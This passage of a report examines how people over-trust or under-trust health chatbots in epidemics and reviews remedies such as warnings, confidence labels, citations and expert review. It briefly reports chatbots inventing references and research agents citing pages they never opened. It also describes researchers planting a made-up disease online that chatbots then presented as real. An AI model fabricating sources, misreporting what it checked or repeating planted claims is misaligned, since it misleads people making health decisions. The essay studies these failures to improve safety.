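Most people can't tell a wrong health answer from a right one by reading it, so they tend to trust both about equally. This does more harm in an epidemic, when one chatbot can give thousands of people the same wrong answer and each of them may infect others. But people who reject correct advice spread disease too, so making everyone more suspicious of chatbots could do as much harm.

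### Can people tell a good answer from a bad one?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this with GPT-3. They took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Based on four physicians' judgments, the researchers classed 56% of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then had 96 people recruited online read a mix of GPT-3's and the doctors' answers without knowing who had written which.

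| Answer | Readers who judged it valid | Trust (out of 5) | Inclination to follow it (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers slightly preferred the more accurate GPT-3 answers, but not by enough to protect them. If they read 100 GPT-3 answers, 44 of which had low accuracy, they would accept about 91 at the rates in the table, including 38 with low accuracy. The share of low-accuracy answers would fall only from 44% of those they read to 42% of those they accepted.

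A separate group of 98 people guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it looks. HealthTap's doctors write short, hurried replies, and one spent half his reply repeating the patient's question. When six other physicians graded the answers without knowing their source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and GPT-3's. "Low accuracy" is also a loose category, because it included answers that three physicians marked "maybe" and the fourth marked "yes". Some of the trust in these answers was therefore reasonable. The readers were also only imagining themselves as the patient, so they had little reason to read carefully.

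GPT-3 is also very old. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings carry over to newer models, which still make things up. That seems right about how hard errors are for lay readers to spot, but accepting nearly every answer does less harm if few of the answers are wrong.

### Where the conversation breaks down

A better model may not be enough, because the user still has to give it the right information and understand its answer. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, that tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read a scenario written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who was exhausted and constantly out of breath. They then had to decide what was probably wrong and what to do, such as see a GP or go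 to hospital. Some used an LLM, while the control group used whatever they liked, such as a search engine or their own knowledge. The LLMs were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026), so all three were 2024 models.

The models did well on standard medical tests without a human user, but people who used them made no better decisions than the control group.

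Bean and colleagues found three causes. Users often didn't know which details the model needed; a nurse with a fever, for example, might not think to mention where she works. The models gave very different answers to slightly different wordings of a question. Many replies also mixed good and bad suggestions, and users struggled to tell them apart. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers also read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, while the models sometimes gave misleading information.

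Only part of this is over-trust. Some participants misunderstood the chatbot's advice or ignored it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026), and ignoring a correct suggestion is under-trust. The trial also doesn't show that chatbots made anyone worse off. Oxford's press release reports that they were no better than search engines, although its subheading calls them "less helpful". For someone who would otherwise have used a search engine, relying on one of these LLMs was no worse on average. Over-trust hurts the person who skips a doctor because she expects the chatbot to do as well for her as it does in exams.

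### The man who replaced his salt

The best-known case of harm shows that a missing detail can matter. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt, sodium chloride, was bad for him. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months replacing it with sodium bromide he had bought online. He then came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

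The doctors never saw the conversation. The man told them he had read in it that bromide can replace chloride, but they think the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, it also suggested bromide. It said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that the man followed ChatGPT's advice, but no one can establish that, and he may have applied a true statement about chemistry to his diet.

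One case can't show how common such harm is. When the case became public, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

### How often are the answers wrong?

Estimates of how reliable chatbots are vary widely. The most quoted one comes from an audit in the journal *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, they classed 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. Answers about vaccines were the best, followed by those about cancer, and answers about nutrition were the worst.

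These figures don't measure how often a chatbot will mislead a user. The models tested are nearly two years old, and the researchers designed the questions to push them towards misinformation. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may have overstated the problem. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person towards ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. An incomplete answer could meet that definition. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, so a chatbot may do much better when the question has one clear answer.

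The audit is more useful as further evidence that a confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy, since the chatbots gave few caveats and declined to answer only 2 of the 250 questions.

Newer models seem to do better, at least on well-studied subjects. In October 2026, during Pennsylvania's measles outbreak, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT about the measles vaccine. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, reports that it generally gave evidence-based answers, including that the vaccine does not cause autism. The CDC's website was disputing that statement at the time, so ChatGPT served parents better on this point than a chatbot limited to the CDC's pages would have. When the testers asked what a parent could tell a doctor to justify refusing the vaccine, ChatGPT instead suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered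 to go through the evidence behind each worry.

This was an informal test of one product, and measles is among the easiest outbreak topics because researchers have studied it for decades. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports a more systematic test of 2026 models, on a wrist injury. Of 44 answers, 8 contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none was potentially harmful. All 8 came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no errors, but with only 11 answers each, either could have a true error rate of 20%.

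Some cues careful readers look for are unreliable too. A few of Jennifer's users trusted it because it linked to good sources. But *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which looks less impressive but is also less misleading. Real sources can also be poor. In November 2026, Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* reported that six chatbots, when asked about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, pointed users to potentially misleading information from private clinics.

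### Automation bias

People tend to favour a machine's suggestion and ignore contrary information, even when it is correct. Psychologists call this automation bias, and much of the early research on it took place in aircraft cockpits. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would never do so based on such an alert alone.

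The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person does something wrong because the machine suggested it, such as returning to work on a day that current rules forbid. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. For example, a father might describe his daughter's cough to a chatbot, get a reply that doesn't mention her fast breathing, and conclude that fast breathing doesn't matter. Omissions are probably harder to catch because there is no false sentence to notice.

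Psychologists explain the bias partly by the effort that checking takes. People check less when they think something else is already doing it. They also rely on machines more when they are under pressure or have no other source available, and many people are in both situations during an epidemic.

People become more careless when a machine is almost always right. This offsets some of the benefit of a better chatbot, but usually not all of it. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and a user catches half of the errors, so 5 get past her. If a better chatbot gets only 2 wrong and she stops checking altogether, she trusts it too much, but only 2 errors get past her. However, when a new virus appears and the error rate goes back up, she may have lost the habit of checking.

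### The robot in the smoke

A staged fire provided striking evidence that people over-trust machines in an emergency. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteers completed a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door to find the robot pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

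All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it get lost. In one variation with other volunteers, the robot pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still followed its directions. Only obvious mistakes during the emergency itself made people question the robot.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) suggests that people kept trusting the robot because it may have become an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. This suggests that urgency matters, although a simulation differs from a smoky corridor in many other ways.

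The volunteers may have been less gullible than they seem. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. People may have guessed that there was no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or assumed they had to follow it to complete the experiment. It is also sensible to think that a machine built for evacuations might know where the fire is. A later experiment makes it less likely that everyone was just cooperating with the researchers. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during what people thought was a different study, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. But this alarm also went off during an experiment, and following the robot wasn't obviously a mistake.

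Chatbot users usually have more time to decide than a person in a smoky corridor, who has only seconds. Someone who wants to know how long to isolate has until the next morning and can check the health department's website. The robot experiment is a better guide to urgent questions, such as whether a child who is struggling to breathe needs an ambulance. It also suggests that a user who has caught her chatbot in an error may still follow it when she is frightened.

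### Rules that change and questions without answers

After officials change a rule, an LLM may keep giving the old one, and DeVerna and colleagues point out that it does so as confidently as it states settled knowledge.

Accuracy scores usually count every question once, but in an outbreak people ask a few questions over and over. The scores can therefore hide how many people get a wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot can answer 100 different questions correctly, and one user in five asks how long to isolate. If the health authority changes the isolation rule and the chatbot still gives the old one, it will score 99% on a test of those questions, but 20% of its users will get a wrong answer. The question people ask most is also likely to be about a rule that officials keep revising.

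Rumours also change quickly. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating that summer, and got misinformation both before and after it published corrections. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), a test for the US broadcaster NPR, found better results. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Neither test was about health, but together they suggest that the risk from a new rumour depends a good deal on which product a person uses.

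Early in an outbreak, nobody may know whether people can spread the virus before they feel ill. If a chatbot says they can't, a user who treats this as settled is trusting the chatbot too much, even if the answer later turns out to be right. Researchers quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) write that clinicians keep several possible diagnoses open and narrow them down as they learn more, while LLMs "collapse prematurely into single answers". They were writing about individual patients, but LLMs may well do the same with questions about a new virus.

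Users can make this worse, because a frightened person wants a yes or a no. A chatbot that says "nobody knows yet, so keep your distance for now" may seem less competent than one that guesses. In the screening hotline experiment, perceived ability was the best predictor of willingness to follow advice.

### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Suppose 10,000 people ask when they may go back to work. If each asks a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 500 people get a wrong answer. If they all ask one chatbot that gives everyone the same reply and has the same 5% chance of being wrong, either everybody gets a wrong answer or nobody does. The average is 500 in both cases.

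In an epidemic the two are not equally bad, because infections multiply. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infected people and runs for ten rounds of infection, and everyone follows the advice they get. An infected person who goes back at the right time infects 0.9 others on average, so the outbreak shrinks, while one who goes back too early infects 1.8.

| Who gives the advice | New infections over ten rounds |
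| --- | --- |
| Independent advisers, 5% of them wrong each time | About 740 |
| One chatbot, right (95% chance) | About 590 |
| One chatbot, wrong for two rounds and then corrected (5% chance) | About 2,200 |
| One chatbot, wrong throughout (5% chance) | About 80,000 |

When independent advisers make scattered mistakes, each infected person infects 0.945 others on average and the outbreak still dies out, but it grows rapidly when people share the same mistake from a chatbot. If nobody corrects the chatbot, the outbreak averages about 4,600 infections across good and bad outcomes, six times as many as with independent advisers who have the same error rate.

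But if the operator corrects the error after two rounds, the chatbot's average falls to about 670, slightly better than the advisers'. A shared error is therefore worse mainly if it lasts, and the operator can correct it with one edit, whereas correcting scattered errors requires finding every adviser who is making them.

Asking someone else is also a poor check when both people use the same chatbot. Two independent advisers will both be wrong only once in 400 times, and if they disagree, the person asking knows that something is wrong. But if her neighbour asked the same chatbot, she hears the same wrong answer twice and feels surer of it. The CDC's manual notes that frightened people look for confirmation before they act, and the neighbour's answer would seem to provide it.

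The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between hotline nurses and chatbots. Nurses on a hotline often read from the same memo, so they can repeat the same mistakes. An LLM may answer differently when people word the question differently, and people can choose among several LLMs, so they may not all get the same wrong answer. The example fits a scripted chatbot best, since it gives the same stored answer to everyone whose question matches.

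Different LLMs can still make the same mistake if they draw on the same source. Swedish researchers tested this by inventing a disease and posting its symptoms, its history and scientific texts about it online. Leading chatbots presented the disease as real and gave people health advice, according to the Slovak news channel ta3's *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026). A user who compared two of them might have concluded that the disease existed. DeVerna and colleagues warn that people who want to cause harm can plant false claims in the same way.

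### Harm that nobody records

A shared error lasts longer if nobody notices it, and DeVerna and colleagues argue that with chatbots, often nobody can. A doctor who gives bad advice leaves a note in the patient's chart. A dangerous drug generates reports, and with enough of them a regulator can see a pattern that no single doctor could. A misleading advertisement is public. But a conversation with a chatbot is normally visible only to the user and the company, and companies don't give researchers access to them. In the bromide case, the doctors learned about ChatGPT only because the patient recovered enough to tell them.

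Users are not much better able to report the harm. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation. In an epidemic the connection is even harder to notice, because the harm often falls on someone else. If a chatbot's advice leads a woman to go back to work two days early and a colleague's father dies three weeks later, nobody involved has any reason to connect his death with the chatbot. Officials will see cases rising without knowing why. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that epidemiologists have no established way to measure people's exposure to AI or its effects on a population's health, and proposes borrowing methods from the study of environmental hazards.

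This can be overstated. Singaporeans exposed Ask Jamie's failure themselves by sharing its replies, though they would have had no reason to share a plausible but outdated isolation period. A health authority that runs its own chatbot can also read the logs and correct the answers, as Jennifer's team did, so DeVerna and colleagues' argument applies mainly to the general-purpose LLMs that most people now use.

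People who face language barriers or have no regular doctor may be most at risk, because they have more reason to depend on a chatbot and fewer chances for a professional to catch its mistakes. In research cited by DeVerna and colleagues, LLMs' health answers were also substantially less accurate and less consistent in other languages than in English.

Such errors could have mattered several times in 2026. There was an Ebola outbreak, and a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship that had sailed from Argentina. Levingstone (2026) wrote in a student newspaper article, *Hantavirus and the Return of Pandemic-Era Fear Mongering*, that seven hantavirus cases had been reported by 8 May and that myths about the virus were spreading on social media. People who use chatbots for health questions presumably asked about it, and the companies hold those conversations. Outside researchers can question a chatbot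 today, but that won't tell them what worried passengers or their families typed in May, which version of the model replied, or what those people did next.

### Rejecting good advice

Distrust also played a part in the outbreaks of Ebola, hantavirus and diphtheria. *Distrust, misinformation have fuelled disease outbreaks around the world this year* (Seale, Middleton and Islam, 2026) describes a similar pattern in all three, although the diseases and places were very different. The paper is about distrust in general, not distrust of chatbots. Still, a person who rejects correct advice to isolate can infect as many others as one who follows wrong advice to go back to work.

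In the example above, the outbreak grows once more than about one in nine infected people go back too early. With independent advisers who are wrong 5% of the time, it shrinks if everyone follows their advice. Suppose warnings about bad advice lead people to reject one answer in ten at random and do the opposite. Out of 100 infected people, 4 or 5 still follow wrong advice and 9 or 10 reject correct advice, so about 14 go back too early. Each infected person then infects 1.03 others on average, so the outbreak grows.

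Blanket distrust is hardest to justify on topics chatbots already handle well, such as the measles vaccine. A parent who has read that half of chatbots' health answers are problematic might dismiss ChatGPT's correct statement that the vaccine doesn't cause autism, and then act on worse information. Rejecting the chatbot's advice does her little harm if she can easily call a good doctor. But if the clinic is closed and her other source is a rumour in a group chat, she may be safer trusting the chatbot a little too much than not at all.

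## What brings trust into line with how reliable the advice is?

Warnings can make people trust a chatbot less, but helping them tell which answers to doubt is much harder. Most remedies researchers have tested either change little or make people reject good and bad advice alike. In an emergency, an operator can probably do more by fixing the chatbot's answers than by asking frightened users to be vigilant.

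### Risk cards against a one-line warning

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning works better than the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". They showed 500 US adults five prepared health conversations on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness, with replies generated by ChatGPT using GPT-5.2 in January 2026. One group of 116 people saw only the usual line, at the bottom of the chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards that each named a risk, explained it and gave an example of a chatbot going wrong. The cards described either the risks of LLMs in general or the risks of using them for health, and half of the versions also explained how LLMs work.

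Participants then rated 11 statements about AI assistants, such as whether they are honest and whether the participant would act on their advice. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones did. Explaining how LLMs work had no significant effect, although the result was close enough (p = 0.07) that a larger study might find a small one.

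The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use an LLM for health. Confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The effects depended on how much people knew about AI, which the researchers measured with two quiz questions. Among those who saw only the usual line, the people who knew least trusted LLMs most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most among people who knew least. Only people who knew more felt more confident after reading the cards, while people who dislike effortful thinking felt less confident. Zhou and colleagues ran at least ten comparisons of this kind, so one or two might look significant by chance. The link between AI knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for this, but the other two links would not.

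The warning cards made LLMs less attractive, relative to a search engine, for medical questions and for advice on living with an illness or impairment, by about 0.3 standard deviations each. They made no significant difference for healthy living or companionship, and people preferred an LLM to a search engine for companionship whichever warning they had seen. Questions about isolating during an outbreak are most like the medical questions, so cards of this kind would probably make people warier of asking an LLM.

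### Why lower trust is not calibration

Zhou and colleagues' participants never had to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Nobody graded the five replies, so it is unknown how much trust they deserved. If all five were correct, the cards reduced justified trust in ChatGPT. People who know more about LLMs trust them less, but they may trust them too little. Confidence doesn't measure skill either, since people can be confident in a wrong judgment.

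The cards also showed only failures, so they would presumably lower trust in an excellent chatbot as much as in a poor one. Many participants commented that they should verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would check or how. One admitted that some of the example replies had seemed fine until the card pointed out the flaw.

Every group received some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show whether the usual warning has any effect. In the German sunscreen experiment, a disclaimer about the chatbot's training data made no significant difference to trust.

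To measure how well trust matches reliability, researchers have to give people both good and bad advice and count how often they follow each. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) did this with 400 people, who answered difficult logic questions, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers made the advice wrong about half the time. Some participants saw the plain advice, some saw it with a constant reminder to verify it, and some saw it with the doubtful words highlighted. Others saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

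| What participants saw | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Advice with a standing reminder | 71% | 56% |
| Advice with doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reasoning without the final answer | 58% | 63% |

These figures leave out cases where the participant already agreed with GPT-4o. The reminder was the only remedy that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and resisting bad advice. That is surprisingly good for a plain disclaimer, but the improvement was only just significant, and no remedy improved the balance when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which someone with a fever and a question about work may not have done.

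Highlighting seems to have made people reject more advice, both good and bad, much as general suspicion did for Ben in the 100-question example. Whether that helps depends on how often the chatbot is right when it and the user disagree. Suppose they disagree 100 times. If the chatbot is right in 50 of those cases, the rates in the table give 55 correct choices with plain advice and 57 with highlighting. If it is right in 90, they give 64 with plain advice and 53 with highlighting. These numbers are only an illustration, because the drop in following good advice could be chance, but they show how a remedy tested on a poor adviser could do harm when used with a good one.

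### Saying how sure the answer is

The wording of an answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 judgments, but the differences are far too large to be chance. It is harder to get an LLM to sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong.

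Current models don't seem to show their uncertainty well enough to help people judge which answers to trust. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US graduates eight hard medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, four of which were wrong. Three of the four groups also saw how uncertain the model was, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or a shade of red behind each word.

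| Uncertainty display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82% | 47% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 56% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 51% |
| Shading for each word | 88% | 58% |

No display significantly improved participants' accuracy, and the shading made them agree with the model more often overall. People who saw the step-by-step scores checked less for themselves, clicking 43% fewer links and doing 28% fewer web searches than people who saw no scores, perhaps because the scores made the answers seem already checked. The researchers deliberately left the scores overconfident, because real ones often are, so better-calibrated scores might give better results.

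People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight young Americans about labels such as "85% confident". Some thought this meant an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was right or matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to check it herself.

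In an experiment, 5,151 US adults saw screenshots of a single question and answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. Across the three subjects, participants rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. They rated answers with a high-confidence label 3.77 and those with a low-confidence label 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

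An operator can do better by naming what is uncertain. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a medical answer only 2 points out of 5 for a general "please consult a doctor", and 3 for naming the missing information, such as a chest X-ray. To earn 5, an answer must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, and where relevant suggest how to find out more. A chatbot might tell the nurse with a fever, "The state's rule is five days. Hospitals may require longer, and I don't know yours, so call your ward before your shift." This takes her a few seconds to read and needs no extra staff. But the rubric grades answers, so researchers still need to test whether such wording improves people's decisions.

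### Links that few people open

Links to sources should let people check an answer, but they also make it look trustworthy to people who never check. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when these came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because checking lowered their trust or because suspicious people were more likely to check.

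Few people check the answers they get. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, but browsing records suggest much less checking. The Pew Research Center followed 900 US adults' web browsing in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). They clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of those visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without a summary. These were searches of every kind, and some answers, such as a film's running time, don't need checking.

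People hardly check sources more when their task is to judge accuracy. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but clicked on them only about 12% of the time. In the coffee experiment described earlier, two thirds of participants never opened a source, even though they could earn a bonus for correct replies.

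A link doesn't prove that the chatbot opened the page. According to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 opened at most 3.5% of the pages they cited when writing research reports, and two models using OpenAI's search tool opened between 9% and 30%. They cited the rest from search results, which may have contained enough text to support the claim but could also have left out an exception further down the page. Frequent citation is also a poor sign of accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its answers to news questions and answered 85% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 85% of its answers and answered 94% correctly.

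Showing the evidence in the chatbot's answer, where people are already looking, would help more. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred short extracts from the source to bare links, because extracts save effort and make fabricated claims easier to spot. A health chatbot could quote the one sentence of the official rule that answers the question and put the link underneath. That would also reduce traffic to the health department's website during a surge. The software must copy the sentence directly from the page, since an LLM could misquote it.

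### Making people think first

Some designers try to keep users from accepting AI advice automatically, for example by withholding it until the user has given her own answer or by asking her why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. It cites an experiment in which people relied less on bad suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong, although stricter versions of such prompts made systems less pleasant to use.

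The effect doesn't always carry over to other decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three different prompts failed to reduce how much the AI biased their judgments, particularly among people who disliked effortful thinking. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people with the same dislike lost confidence after reading the cards. Prompts to think may therefore help these people least, even though they need the most help.

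It also takes time. When Bo and colleagues withheld the final answer on the bean question, participants spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own first guess. A user who is slowed down may give up and ask someone less reliable, and for a parent whose child is struggling to breathe, any delay is dangerous. A prompt is better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether to visit a grandmother at the weekend. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) suggests giving health users a space for notes beside the chat, with questions that help them judge whether they know enough to decide.

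A gentler approach is to flag individual replies that look doubtful. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that sends each exchange to a second LLM, by default from another company, and highlights passages that seem overconfident, flattering or invented. Nearly all of the 45 frequent chatbot users who tried it for two weeks said they had become more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in their behavior. The tool takes little time because it doesn't stop the conversation. However, this default setup shares people's health questions with another company, and the second LLM may know no more than the chatbot about a rule that changed yesterday.

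### Dates, refusals and a person to talk to

Putting a date on an answer gives users a specific reason to trust or doubt it. If a chatbot writes "five days, according to the rule of 1 December, which we last checked this morning", a user who heard on the radio that the rule changed at noon knows the answer is out of date. The date must come from the health authority's records, because an LLM could put today's date on last month's rule. Reading the date takes users almost no effort, but somebody has to check the rule every day, even when it hasn't changed. The case for dates rests mainly on common sense, and some users may take a recent date as proof that the whole answer is right.

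A chatbot can also decline to answer, which protects the operator from blame but protects the user only if her next source is better. If the chatbot is 70% likely to be right about whether she should isolate, and a nurse is right 95% of the time, it should send her to the nurse. But if she can't get through to the nurse and her alternative is a group chat that is right half the time, the chatbot should answer and say plainly what it doesn't know. Chatbots should therefore often refuse less during a surge in demand, except on questions where a mistake could kill, such as the dose of a drug for a baby.

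Zhou and colleagues suggest telling users when they need a professional, though they did not test this. Handing users over to a person would also require enough staff to take the calls. Quebec's health line took about 6,000 calls on a typical day before the pandemic. If a chatbot received 100,000 questions a day and handed over 5% of them, such a line would get 5,000 more calls. At 20%, it would get 20,000 more, and people with urgent problems would wait behind people whose questions were awkward but not urgent.

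An operator therefore has to ration handovers to nurses, and should prioritize them by how much danger the user is in rather than by how unsure the chatbot is. Someone who mentions trouble breathing needs the emergency number at once, without further questions, but someone with an unusual job can wait until the next day for a written reply. With the user's permission, the chatbot can pass on the conversation so the nurse doesn't have to repeat its questions.

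### What the operator can do

None of these remedies improves the answers themselves. The most direct way to do that is to have experts review them, as Jennifer's volunteers did. Health agencies can't check the millions of variants that an LLM may produce, as DeVerna and colleagues point out, but experts can write answers to the most common questions. The software can then show those answers word for word and leave rarer questions to the LLM. This takes experts' time, which is scarcest during a surge, so the operator needs to recruit them beforehand.

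Reading a random sample of live conversations catches common errors quickly but can miss rare ones. Suppose a chatbot has 50,000 conversations a day and staff read 200 of them. An error that affects 1% of conversations will appear in the sample on 87% of days. An error that affects 0.1% will appear on only 18% of days, although it reaches 50 people every day. Staff also have to recognise the error when they read it. They should therefore test the chatbot directly as well, whenever a rule changes, by asking about that rule in many wordings and in every language the chatbot offers. Users should know that staff may read what they type.

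When staff find an error, correcting it publicly is likely to reduce trust. Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer they had seen was right. Among those who had seen a confidence label or statement, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Participants had seen only that one answer, so an operator with a good record would probably lose less trust. But if the operator fixes the answer without announcing it, people who already have the wrong rule will go on following it. An operator that reaches people through WhatsApp, as the one in Chaco did, could send them a correction. A chatbot on a public website usually can't, so the operator has to post the old answer, the new one and the time of the change where people will see them.

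For commercial LLMs, DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a legal right to their own health conversations, so they can show a harmful one to a doctor. They also want such cases reported and pooled, as regulators do with reports of drug side effects. They call for independent researchers to have direct access, because companies left to do this themselves would decide what counts as harm. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access, but compliance has fallen well short of the law.

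Operators should also test a chatbot with ordinary users before releasing it. In the Oxford trial, models that did well on medical tests gave their users no advantage over people who used other sources. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, asks whether Britain's National Health Service should respond by teaching the public to use chatbots more safely, although it has no obvious mandate to do so. Lessons might remind people to mention where they work or how long they have been ill, but few will take a course in the first week of an outbreak, so it is quicker to have the chatbot ask for these details.

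The World Health Organization first published its guidance on large multimodal models (LLMs that can also handle images or sound) in January 2024. The guidance recommends that developers involve potential users from the early stages of design, and that governments require independent audits after release for models used on a large scale.

A useful test can be quick and cheap. Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study took about 24 minutes each and earned $12 an hour, so paying the 192 people in the final sample cost roughly $900. A health authority could run a similar test in a few days by mixing some outdated rules into its own chatbot's answers, and explain this to participants afterwards. The test should count both the good answers people follow and the bad ones they reject, and it should include people who are anxious, read poorly or speak another language. Villavicencio and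 colleagues tested only graduates, who are among the people least likely to need the help.
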